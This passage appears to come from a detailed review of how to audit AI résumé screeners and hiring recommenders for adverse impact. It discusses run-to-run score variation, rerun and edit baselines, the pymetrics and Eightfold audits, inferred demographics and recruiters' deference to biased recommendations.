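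Barach tested the method on logistic regressions, which are much simpler than language models, and on public datasets instead of job applications. The larger test used US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as passing. The impact ratio was 0.078 for women and 0.386 for people who were not white. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the ratios rose to 0.449 and 0.582, still well below 0.80. The rest of the disparity came through education, working hours and other features that the audit counted as legitimate qualifications.

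The method was good at finding individuals to review. The 5% of decisions with the largest shifts included 55% of the people who would have passed but for their protected characteristics, compared with 6% in a random sample. Reversing decisions automatically looks much less attractive. The audit flagged 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that would have become passes. The other 7.1% must have been passes that would have become rejections, and the system passed only 12.8% of people originally. Barach's figures imply that men's pass rate would fall from about 18% to 8%, while women's would rise only from about 1.4% to 3.6%. Most of the improvement in the ratio would come from rejecting more men.

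The method would be harder to apply to a language model reading résumés. Census records list sex and race in separate columns, but a résumé can signal them through a name, a college, a club or its wording. The auditor would have to decide which of these signals to replace, and some also describe real qualifications. The auditor would also need to run the model repeatedly on both versions to separate the effect of the group signal from run-to-run variation.

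## Experiments that rerun the model or reword its input

In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured run-to-run variation by sending models the same résumés repeatedly, and others tested harmless edits such as typing errors or a new layout. Recent models gave most candidates similar scores each time, but the remaining differences could change a shortlist about as much as stating the candidate's race or gender did.

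### Seven runs on the same 572 résumés

Ul Haq and colleagues took 572 résumés in 11 occupations from a public collection and matched each occupation with one job description, which gave them 11 pools of 41 to 65 candidates. Four models scored every résumé seven times with no change to the input. Two of them, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are ordinary language models from OpenAI. The other two, JEV and Laya, are decision models, a newer kind of system that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing text.

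Each model answered seven questions, such as what share of the required skills appeared in the résumé, on scales with four or five levels. Ordinary software then combined the answers into a weighted score from 0 to 100. Required skills carried the most weight, 30 points spread over four steps, so if a model answered "most" in one run and "about half" in another, the candidate's score typically moved by 7.5 points.

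| Model | ICC | Typical SD of one résumé's score | Pass/fail results that differ from the résumé's usual one | Shortlist disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.942 | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.987 | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.999 | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The pass/fail column uses a cutoff of 50. To measure shortlist disagreement, the researchers averaged each résumé's seven scores and took the five résumés with the highest averages in each pool as a reference shortlist. They counted how many of those five were missing from the top five in each run. With GPT-6 Luna, about three in ten were missing.

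Psychologists usually call an ICC of 0.90 or more excellent, and both OpenAI models exceed 0.90. Their shortlists still varied because the ICC reflects differences among all the résumés, including those between obviously strong and weak ones. A shortlist depends on the few candidates around fifth place, whose scores are close together. The language models also picked a single level for each question, so many candidates had the same total. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to these ties. The decision models spread their probabilities over the levels, which produced finer scores.

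### Comparing group signals with plain reruns

The team then added one line to the top of each résumé, either stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or giving a name that suggested one of these. They rescored each edited résumé, kept the other candidates' scores unchanged, and counted how many candidates dropped out of the original top five.

With GPT-6 Luna, between 24.5% and 50.0% of shortlisted candidates dropped off the shortlist, depending on which signal was added, while plain reruns disagreed on 29.6%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the range was 3.7% to 14.8%, and plain reruns disagreed on 18.3%. The line "Ethnicity: Asian" removed half of GPT-6 Luna's shortlisted candidates, and "Ethnicity: White" removed 38.9%. An auditor who ran GPT-6 Luna only once might have attributed the whole 50.0% to the Asian label, because a single run doesn't show how much the shortlist changes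 without any edit.

The two tests are not quite comparable, because every candidate's score can change in a plain rerun but only one can change in the test of group signals. The shortlist is therefore more likely to change in a plain rerun, which may explain why GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists changed less with a group signal than without one. A closer baseline would rescore one unchanged résumé at a time and keep the other candidates' scores fixed.

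No group signal had a statistically significant effect on either OpenAI model's average scores or ranks, but this does not show that the models were unbiased. JEV showed significant effects, although the largest was only 0.37 points. GPT-6 Luna's estimated effects were about as large as JEV's, but its run-to-run variation was eight times greater.

The difference between two GPT-6 Luna scores for the same résumé has an SD of about √2 × 4.11 = 5.8 points. Averaging over 572 résumés reduces this to 5.8/√572 = 0.24 points, so variation between reruns alone gives an estimated effect a margin of error of about ±0.5 points. For JEV the margin is ±0.06 points. A bias of 0.2 points would therefore be detectable in JEV's scores but not in GPT-6 Luna's. The true margins are somewhat wider, because the same signal also changes some résumés' scores more than others.

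The null result limits how large an average bias could be. GPT-6 Luna's scores have a total standard deviation of about 17 points. If they follow a bell curve, a two-point penalty would lower a group's selection rate from 50% to 45.3%, an impact ratio of 0.91, or from 10% to 8.1%, a ratio of 0.81. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, and the experiment should have detected a penalty of that size. But the researchers used only one job description per occupation and two names for most groups, and did not test combinations of race and gender. A larger penalty could still exist for a particular job or for a group such as black men.

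### Why six groups differ more than two reruns

A baseline of reruns can also mislead if it compares the wrong quantities, as it did in the early draft of AgentFairBench. The finished version by Morla and colleagues contains 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage by four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The names in the profiles suggest white, black and Hispanic men and women. In the hiring task, the model scores each version of a profile from 0 to 100 and decides whether to advance the candidate.

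The draft divided the range of the six scores by the difference between two reruns. To see why this exaggerates bias, suppose that names make no difference. The six scores are then six random draws from the same distribution. Any value x lies inside their range unless all six scores are above it or all six are below it. If F is the chance that a single score falls below x, then with k scores

chance that x lies inside the range = 1 − Fᵏ − (1 − F)ᵏ

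At the middle of the distribution, F is 1/2. With two scores the chance is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. With six scores it is 1 − 1/64 − 1/64 = 0.97. Adding up these chances over every possible value of x gives the average width of the range. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average width is 1.128σ with two scores and 2.534σ with six, and

2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25

Without any bias, the range across six groups is therefore on average 2.25 times the difference between two runs, close to the draft's 2.4. The factor is 1.50 for three groups and 2.73 for ten.

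Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If every candidate has a 10% chance of advancing, two decisions differ 18% of the time, but six decisions are not all the same 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

Morla and colleagues corrected the error by comparing the range across six groups with the range expected from six reruns. The uncorrected ratio was above 1 in 32 of 40 comparisons, but the corrected ratio was above 1 in only 10. Those 10 came from settings where the model gave almost the same output on every rerun, so the team was dividing by a number close to zero.

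The corrected range can still miss a small, consistent bias because it does not depend on which group scores highest. If white men scored one point lower than everyone else on every profile, reruns that moved scores by several points would hide the gap within each profile, but averaging across profiles would reveal it. The team therefore also shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled averages differed as much as the real ones. This test does not require the scores to follow a bell curve.

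In the main analysis, four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt had significant differences after correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average in each, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

Only one of the 34 combinations had an impact ratio below 0.80. When Sonnet made hiring decisions without being told to reason first, it advanced 50.0% of profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. Morla and colleagues do not present this as a finding of adverse impact. The 24 profiles were invented and deliberately chosen, so they do not represent a population of applicants. The ratio comes from the same data as the main test, so it does not independently confirm that test's result. The four-fifths rule also does not account for sampling error,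 which is large with so few profiles.

The counts support their caution. Sonnet decided on each of the 24 profiles twice, so the rates correspond to 24 and 31 passes out of 48. One more pass for white men would have raised the ratio to 25/31 = 0.81, above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies that wrote the Guidelines thought it generally wrong to act on a difference that a single decision could reverse.

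### Why outputs differ at a temperature of zero

Morla and colleagues sent Llama three identical requests at a temperature of zero and got two different decisions. They ran the model locally, so a commercial service did not cause the variation.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In the arithmetic that most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up enormous numbers of products to calculate the probabilities for each token. The hardware splits this work into parts that run at the same time, and the split can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The same résumé can therefore lead to slightly different probabilities on a busy server and a quiet one. This matters only when two tokens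 are almost equally likely, but a longer reply gives that more chances to happen.

Yorke found a pattern consistent with this explanation when GPT-4.1 judged pairs of chatbot answers. When the model reasoned before giving a verdict, between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, depending on the instructions. When it gave only the verdict, between 2.0% and 7.0% changed. Reply length may not fully explain the difference, because some of the verdict-only prompts also left out other instructions. With one of those prompts, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the shorter format made the judge more repeatable partly by making it pick a winner less often.

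### Edits that leave the qualifications unchanged

Rerunning the model on an identical file does not cover all the accidental variation applicants face. Two people with the same record may use different templates, and one may have had a chatbot polish the wording.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé: an original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of jumbled text that reading a PDF can produce. An automatic check removed five of the 510 résumés because the rewriting might have changed the qualifications. Six small open models then scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same job.

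Putting both candidates' résumés into a different style changed the result of the comparison in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so a change there might do no harm, but these pairs were too few to account for all the changes. Llama 3.1 8B identified the stronger candidate most often, in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its results still changed with the style.

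Chen and Xiao did not compare these figures with reruns of unchanged résumés, so some of the changes could be run-to-run variation. The models were also much smaller than the ones an employer would probably use. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the simulated PDF errors changed 47.2% of results, AI polishing changed 40.4%, and extra words changed 25.2%.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (*Small Changes, Large Consequences*, 2025) used harmless edits as a baseline for measuring bias. They tested four embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. Changing a name to one from another racial or gender group pushed an average of 45.75% of the top five résumés out of the top five. The researchers also swapped names within the same group, introduced typing errors in ten characters, and replaced line breaks with spaces. The models were sometimes about as sensitive to changes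 unrelated to race or gender as to a change of group, so much of the 45.75% may reflect a general sensitivity to small edits.

But general sensitivity to small edits does not easily explain which groups did well. With Cohere's embedding model, white women were the most common group among the top 10% of résumés in 48% of cases, and black men in 4%. With Mistral's model, white men were the most common group in 73% of cases, and white women in 5%. If the models had only reacted at random to small edits, each of the four groups should have come first about equally often. These percentages do not show how large each group's lead was, so they can't be converted into impact ratios.

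Harmless edits are an especially useful baseline for a scorer that always gives the same résumé the same score. Laya's scores never changed in seven runs, so any effect of a group signal would exceed its rerun baseline of zero. Ul Haq and colleagues found that almost any added line lowered a résumé's rank. Adding "Gender: Male" removed 17.6% of shortlisted candidates from the shortlist, and adding "Gender: Female" removed 15.7%. The similar figures suggest that the extra line itself caused most of the effect, though either figure would suggest a strong gender bias if compared with zero.

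Sensitivity to presentation can cause adverse impact if groups tend to present themselves differently. If older templates confuse the software that reads PDFs, and women use them more often than men, a larger share of women will be rejected for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. The employer's selection rates would reflect this, but a name-swap experiment would not. If both groups use those templates equally often, the effect on the impact ratio may be negligible, even though some applicants are still rejected because of their template.

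### Can the models recognize a better candidate?

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Kevin Webster tested the repeatability and judgment of 13 versions of eight free AI services, using résumés for a finance director, a human resources manager and a fraud executive. Each résumé appeared under 18 names, and every model scored each named résumé three times. Ten of the 13 models had an intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of consistency, of at least 0.75. Scores shifted significantly between runs in 13 of the 39 combinations of model and résumé, more than chance would explain. The largest shift was a drop of 9.1 points, which could put a candidate near a fixed cutoff below it.

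Grok 3 had an ICC of only 0.083, even though its scores for some nameless résumés barely changed. This can happen when a model gives nearly everyone the same score, because even tiny changes then make up most of the variance. For two of the three résumés, Grok 3 also gave every racial and gender group the same average score as the nameless version, which might look like evidence of fairness.

Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For the human resources job, GPT-4o gave the human resources résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. With a cutoff of 80, Grok 3 would have passed all three, and an employer screening similar applicants would get an impact ratio close to 1. Webster uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for cases like this, where a model seems unbiased because it hardly distinguishes between candidates.

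In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 186 job descriptions to build pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other. They asked nine models to choose the better candidate or abstain. They also included equally qualified pairs, for which the right answer was to abstain.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 99% of pairs when that candidate had three extra qualifications. When the candidate had one, it did so in 87% of pairs if Claude had written the résumés and 93% if Gemini had. The corresponding figures were 83% and 90% for GPT-5, and 50% and 59% for GPT-4o-mini. Most models' errors were abstentions, but Llama 3.1 8B usually chose the weaker candidate when it made a mistake. Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers used real résumés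 from Reddit.

Models that were good at choosing the stronger candidate were not always good at recognizing a tie. For software engineering jobs, Gemma 3 12B chose the stronger candidate in 96% of unequal pairs but abstained in only 37% of equal ones. Llama 3.3 70B abstained in 96% of equal pairs but chose the stronger candidate in only 72% of unequal ones. An auditor who tested only equal candidates would prefer Llama, although it was much worse at identifying the stronger candidate. When the researchers forced the models to choose between equal candidates, white men tended to have the lowest selection rate, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

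The newer models also showed no sign that more repeatable scores are more accurate. Ul Haq and colleagues tested their models on 1,759 pairings of a résumé with a job description, which a public dataset labels as suitable or unsuitable. If someone picks one suitable and one unsuitable pairing at random, GPT-6 Luna has about a 65% chance of giving the suitable one the higher score. The chance is 64% for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose scores vary much less from run to run, and 50% for guessing. Errors in the dataset's labels could make the models look worse than they are.

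### Steady averages and changing individuals

When Yorke reran the chatbot comparison with the standard instructions, 56 outcomes shifted toward one chatbot and 49 toward the other, so the average stayed steady. Across 17 runs with eight sets of instructions, only 26.4% of the outcomes never changed.

A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when GPT-4.1 had rated the two answers equal, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one of them. Small changes in the average score could also affect a ranking. The tested chatbot ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in three identical runs because several competitors had almost the same score. Similarly, a small change in score could move a job candidate near the cutoff on or off a shortlist.

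Adverse impact analysis does not detect changes in individual results that leave each group's pass rate the same. Suppose 80 of 200 women pass a screen, and on a second run eight of them fail while eight other women pass. If the men's pass rate also stays the same, neither the impact ratio nor the z-test result changes, even though 16 women have different results.

### Do yes-or-no criteria make scores more repeatable?

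Employers may be able to reduce this variation by asking the model narrower questions. The best evidence comes from exam grading. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 435 handwritten geometry exams four times. The model checked the answers against 28 explicit criteria, and ordinary software added up the points.

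The ICC was 0.991, and two runs agreed on 98.4% of the individual criteria. Two runs gave a student the same total in 67.5% of comparisons, and the group's average score stayed between 15.09 and 15.18 out of 40. Even so, 23 students (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Their average score was 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20.

Schaus and Ronval did not also ask the model for a single overall grade, so they cannot show how much of this consistency came from the criteria. GPT-6.1 Sol had almost as high an ICC (0.987) when it scored résumés on multi-level questions, but nearly one in five of its shortlisted candidates still changed between runs. The two ICCs are not directly comparable, because an ICC also depends on how much the candidates differ from one another.

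The model was most consistent on criteria that left little room for interpretation. On most criteria about equations and exact values, it gave the same answer in all four runs for more than 96% of students. On two criteria in an open-ended proof, it did so for only 88.3% and 91.5%. A résumé screener would probably be more consistent about whether an accounts clerk has used a particular accounting program than about whether the clerk's experience is "relevant". But an employer that kept only the easily checked criteria might leave out qualities that matter more for the job.

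## Records of real applicants

The agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for records of real applicants, which include the differences between groups that a name-swap experiment leaves out. Aylin Caliskan, co-author of the 2024 study of embedding models, told the University of Washington (2025) that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because the data is sensitive. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of impact ratios from a generative language model that an employer was using to screen applicants. The closest evidence comes from an older kind of screening software, a vendor's test of language models on past candidates, and a Danish recruitment agency.

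### Four million applications screened by pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5.

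These classifiers were not language models. They scored gameplay rather than résumés, and always gave the same gameplay the same score. The study therefore provides little evidence about how language models treat applicants, but it shows what adverse impact analysis can find in good records.

| Group | Selection rate, all jobs combined | Positions analyzed | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
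|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

With all jobs combined, the selection rate for Black applicants was 0.90 of the rate for white applicants, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a combined analysis with a similarly reassuring result. But the position counts show disparities that the combined rate does not. They include only positions where the impact ratio was below 0.80 and the difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

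Chance is unlikely to explain the adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions. The data included about as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants, so chance should have produced similar counts for both, but only six positions had adverse impact against Hispanic applicants. The gaps in selection rates were also large, and averaged 29 percentage points across the 39,986 applications that Black applicants sent to the 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that 11,513 more of those applications would have succeeded at the selection rate of the most successful group.

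A quarter of the applications from black applicants went to a tenth of the positions, partly because some jobs attract far more applicants than others. Popular jobs also provide more data, which makes a real disparity easier to detect.

In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible reason for the later disparities is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from those in the training data. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told HR Dive that the results were a surprise because pymetrics had seemed likely to be an example of best practice.

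The results do not show that any employer broke the law. Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, so US law may not cover many of the decisions. The researchers also had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the classifiers picked good employees. Bana suggested that employers let a random subset of applicants through the screen and see how they perform, because otherwise employers never learn how the people they rejected would have done.

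The company shared its data for the study voluntarily, which few other vendors are likely to do. Its owner, Harver, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### What a generative scorer would take away

Because the classifiers were repeatable, the researchers could see what would have happened if people had applied for other jobs. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 models, which produced results for 939 people. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but the models tended to reject the same people. An applicant would need to apply for 25 related positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

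The real applications showed the same pattern. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. That fell to 4% among those who applied for ten, but this group had only 522 people, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

An employer with a generative scorer could still calculate an impact ratio from its saved decisions without rerunning the model. But it could not reconstruct a decision exactly, because a rerun would produce a new score. The employer would need many runs to estimate an applicant's chance of passing, and it could not make that estimate if the provider had withdrawn the model version or nobody had saved the prompt.

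Each pymetrics record also includes the score and an identifier for the classifier that produced it. A record that named only the language model would not show whether the employer had changed the prompt.

Run-to-run variation in scores could make repeated rejection less common. Suppose ten employers use the same scorer and cutoff. With a fixed classifier, someone just below the cutoff fails all ten times. If that person has a 50% chance of passing each time with a language model, the chance of failing all ten is about 0.1%. Someone far below the cutoff would still fail everywhere.

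### A vendor compares language models with its own product

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, tested nine language models on about 10,000 pairings of a real candidate with a job from 2023 and 2024. All four authors work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they compared the models with Eightfold's product, Match Score. Match Score did better than the language models on nearly every measure.

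The researchers removed names and other personal details from the résumés, then had each model rate how well each candidate suited the job. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median, a cutoff similar to the one in New York City's audit rules. Candidates had reported their own race and gender, which the models did not see. This table gives the lowest impact ratio of any group.

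| Model | Lowest ratio by race | 95% interval | Lowest ratio by race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.957 | 0.90 to 1.02 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.809 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.773 | 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.718 | not reported | 0.603 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.667 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.666 |

DeepSeek R1 was the only language model to pass the four-fifths rule by race, and none passed when the researchers combined race and gender. GPT-4.1 had the lowest combined ratio, at 0.603.

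The intervals for DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash all include 0.80, so it is unclear from these data whether the three models would pass the rule with more candidates. Small groups strongly affect the results. GPT-4o's lowest ratio is for Native American candidates, and the width of the interval suggests there were only a few hundred. Without that group, its lowest ratio would be 0.841, which passes.

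### Can noise explain the gaps?

Anzenberg and colleagues argue that because selection rates vary so much between groups, the disparities must come from "inherent bias" in the language models rather than noise. A wide spread does not prove this, because comparing the highest and lowest rates among many groups exaggerates differences. If each of the 14 combinations of race and gender had 150 people, each with a 60% chance of selection, the lowest impact ratio would be roughly 0.80 by chance alone.

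Still, chance is a poor explanation for these results. GPT-4o's ratio by race is more than five standard errors below 1, too far for chance even after allowing for the many possible comparisons between groups. Match Score assessed the same candidates in the same groups, and its lowest combined ratio was 0.906. If small groups alone could push a ratio down to 0.60, Match Score's lowest ratio would probably have been lower too.

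The researchers did not report any reruns, but independent run-to-run variation usually moves the ratio toward 1, so it would not normally create a gap like this. They tested only one prompt, and a different prompt could change the ratio more than a rerun would.

Ruling out chance does not establish inherent bias, because the groups' qualifications may have differed. The researchers knew which candidates had gone on to an interview, an offer or a job, but they did not report a comparison of selection rates among successful candidates from each group. They also combined many kinds of jobs. If Asian candidates applied more often for jobs that closely matched their experience, they would have a higher selection rate even if the models treated all applicants for the same job alike.

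The ratios also exaggerate some differences between language models. GPT-4o selected about 68% of candidates and Llama 4 Maverick about 54%, presumably because many candidates tied at the median. Their impact ratios for Native American candidates were 0.77 and 0.70. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between Asian and Native American candidates was about half a standard deviation for both models, so GPT-4o's ratio is higher mainly because it selected more people.

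That does not explain Match Score's advantage, since it selected fewer candidates than GPT-4o yet had a much smaller gap between groups. It also predicted success better. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate picked at random, Match Score had an 85% chance of scoring the successful one higher, compared with 77% for the best language models. But the data came from Eightfold's own audit, and recruiters may have seen the Match Score when they decided whom to interview, in which case it was partly predicting its own influence. An independent test on applicants whom no version of Match Score had screened would be more convincing.

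### When applicants do not state their race

Race was missing for 59.8% of the applicants in the pymetrics data and gender for 52.0%. Some employers did not let pymetrics ask, and applicants could decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported race and excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it. They expect their results to understate total adverse impact because they could not count disparities in the excluded positions or among people who did not answer.

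Missing answers can also distort an individual ratio in either direction. Suppose 500 of 1,000 white applicants pass a screen and 380 of 1,000 black applicants do, for a ratio of 0.76. Half of the white applicants who pass state their race, as do half of those who fail. Among black applicants, 50% of those who pass and 40% of those who fail do so. The records then show 190 passes among 438 black applicants, or 43%, while the white pass rate stays at 50%. The ratio rises to 0.87, so the employer appears to meet the four-fifths rule when it does not.

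Something similar may have affected Eightfold's data. GPT-4o selected 64.4% of Native American women and 61.2% of Native American men, but only 59.3% of all Native American candidates. The overall rate can be lower than both only if some candidates stated their race but not their gender, and GPT-4o selected them at a lower rate.

Missing data is an even bigger problem for combinations of race and gender. The average position in the pymetrics data had about 89 applications from people who identified as black, and 39 from black women. With 39 black women and a much larger comparison group, a test would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. Even so, 44% of black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with 35% for black men. The analysis compared each group with the most successful combination,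 which is a stricter comparison than the one by race alone.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that the chance of a missing answer can depend on a person's group, and warns that an audit with missing labels may be unable to show whether an attempt to reduce a disparity worked.

### Guessing race from names

An employer without self-reported data could try to infer it. The most common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with where they live. For each racial group, the analyst multiplies two numbers:

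share of people with that surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in that area

The analyst then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are black and 40% are white, and the applicant lives in an area that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its white residents. The estimated chance that the applicant is black is 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3), or 33%.

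Such guesses are often wrong. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% for Florida voters and notes that BISG often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as white. The method also works poorly for rare surnames. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), the Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for names that appear at least 100 times, and most other countries lack the necessary data.

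Random errors in guessing applicants' race make the groups' pass rates look more alike. If white applicants pass at 50% and black applicants at 38%, the true ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Suppose 15% of the people in each guessed group actually belong to the other. The guessed white group then passes at 48.2% and the guessed black group at 39.8%, so the measured ratio is 0.83 and the employer passes the four-fifths rule.

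But errors in guessed race are not random. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared guessed with self-reported race using North Carolina voter records and car insurance prices. They found that guessing could shrink or exaggerate a disparity. In hiring, if affluent black applicants are more likely to pass and BISG labels them as white, those still labeled black will have a lower selection rate than black applicants as a whole.

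Analysts can reduce some of these errors. The system in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses each person's estimated probabilities instead of assigning a single race, though errors in the probabilities still affect the result. Xin and colleagues describe a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes after accounting for race, location and other known factors. Auditors worry that a language model will respond to names, which could violate that assumption and make the correction fail.

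The argument for guessing applicants' race or gender is that disparities might otherwise go unmeasured. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) distinguishes predicting one person's gender from estimating a disparity across a group, and notes that in 2013 a US regulator used guessed race to detect disparities in car loans. By contrast, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) bars inferred demographics from the city's bias audits and requires employers to publish how many people fall into an unknown category.

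Guessed demographics seem most useful for deciding where to look for a problem. A ratio close to 0.80 means little if a modest error rate in the guesses could move it across the threshold.

### A recommender in everyday use

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied a system that recruiters were using. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, introduced software in 2023 that recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of over 180,000 résumés. The software processes a job advertisement and a résumé together to predict how well they match, but it does not generate text. Recruiters can check the recommendations before searching the database themselves, or skip them.

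The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each month, the researchers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men. They calculated the same ratio for the software's top recommendations, taking as many candidates for each vacancy as the recruiter had contacted.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
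| Software's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.854 |

These are not impact ratios as the Guidelines define them, because the people in the database had not applied for the jobs. If Jobindex handled more vacancies in fields where men are the majority, the ratio could fall below 1 without any bias. But women were also underrepresented within 85% of job categories, so the mix of vacancies probably doesn't fully explain the ratio.

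Recruiters chose which recommendations to check, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect the kinds of vacancies involved. A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the software's top recommendations and 0.791 for the candidates the recruiters contacted from the list. The recruiters therefore reduced the disparity, even though Jobindex hid names, photos and gender from them.

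Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021, so the researchers inferred it from first names where necessary. Inferring gender is much easier than guessing race. In tests, the method identified a gender for 94.5% of people and was about 99% accurate for those people. The trends were the same when the researchers used only self-reported gender.

### How closely people follow recommendations

If a person reviews a model's score, the final decision may differ from it. According to the University of Washington, about 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they did not reject applicants without human review. But review offers little protection if people simply accept the model's recommendation.

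Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants saw five invented résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were white men, and the other two were black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control the bias.

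For high-status jobs, participants with no recommendations chose more white than nonwhite candidates 49% of the time. When a moderately biased system favored white candidates in 74% of cases, participants did so in 75%. When the system always favored white candidates, participants did so in 90% of cases. They followed recommendations that favored nonwhite candidates about as closely.

These percentages are not selection rates. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so even if they always followed a system that recommended only white candidates, the impact ratio would be 0.50. Their actual choices correspond to ratios of about 0.71 with moderate bias and 0.58 with severe bias. Both fall below the four-fifths threshold, whereas the ratio without recommendations was close to 1.

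Recruiters might behave differently, since the participants were not hiring for a real job and had little time. But hiring experience did not significantly change the results, and some participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand appeared to shift choices by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant, so this is weak evidence that training on unconscious bias helps.

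The Jobindex recruiters had more freedom to depart from the software's suggestions than the participants in the experiment did. They could search the whole database and contact about 20 people per vacancy, whereas the participants chose three from a list of five. Neither study tested what happens when a generative model also writes a persuasive explanation for its score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing decisions made with no AI, with only a prediction, and with a prediction supported by evidence from the application. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others.

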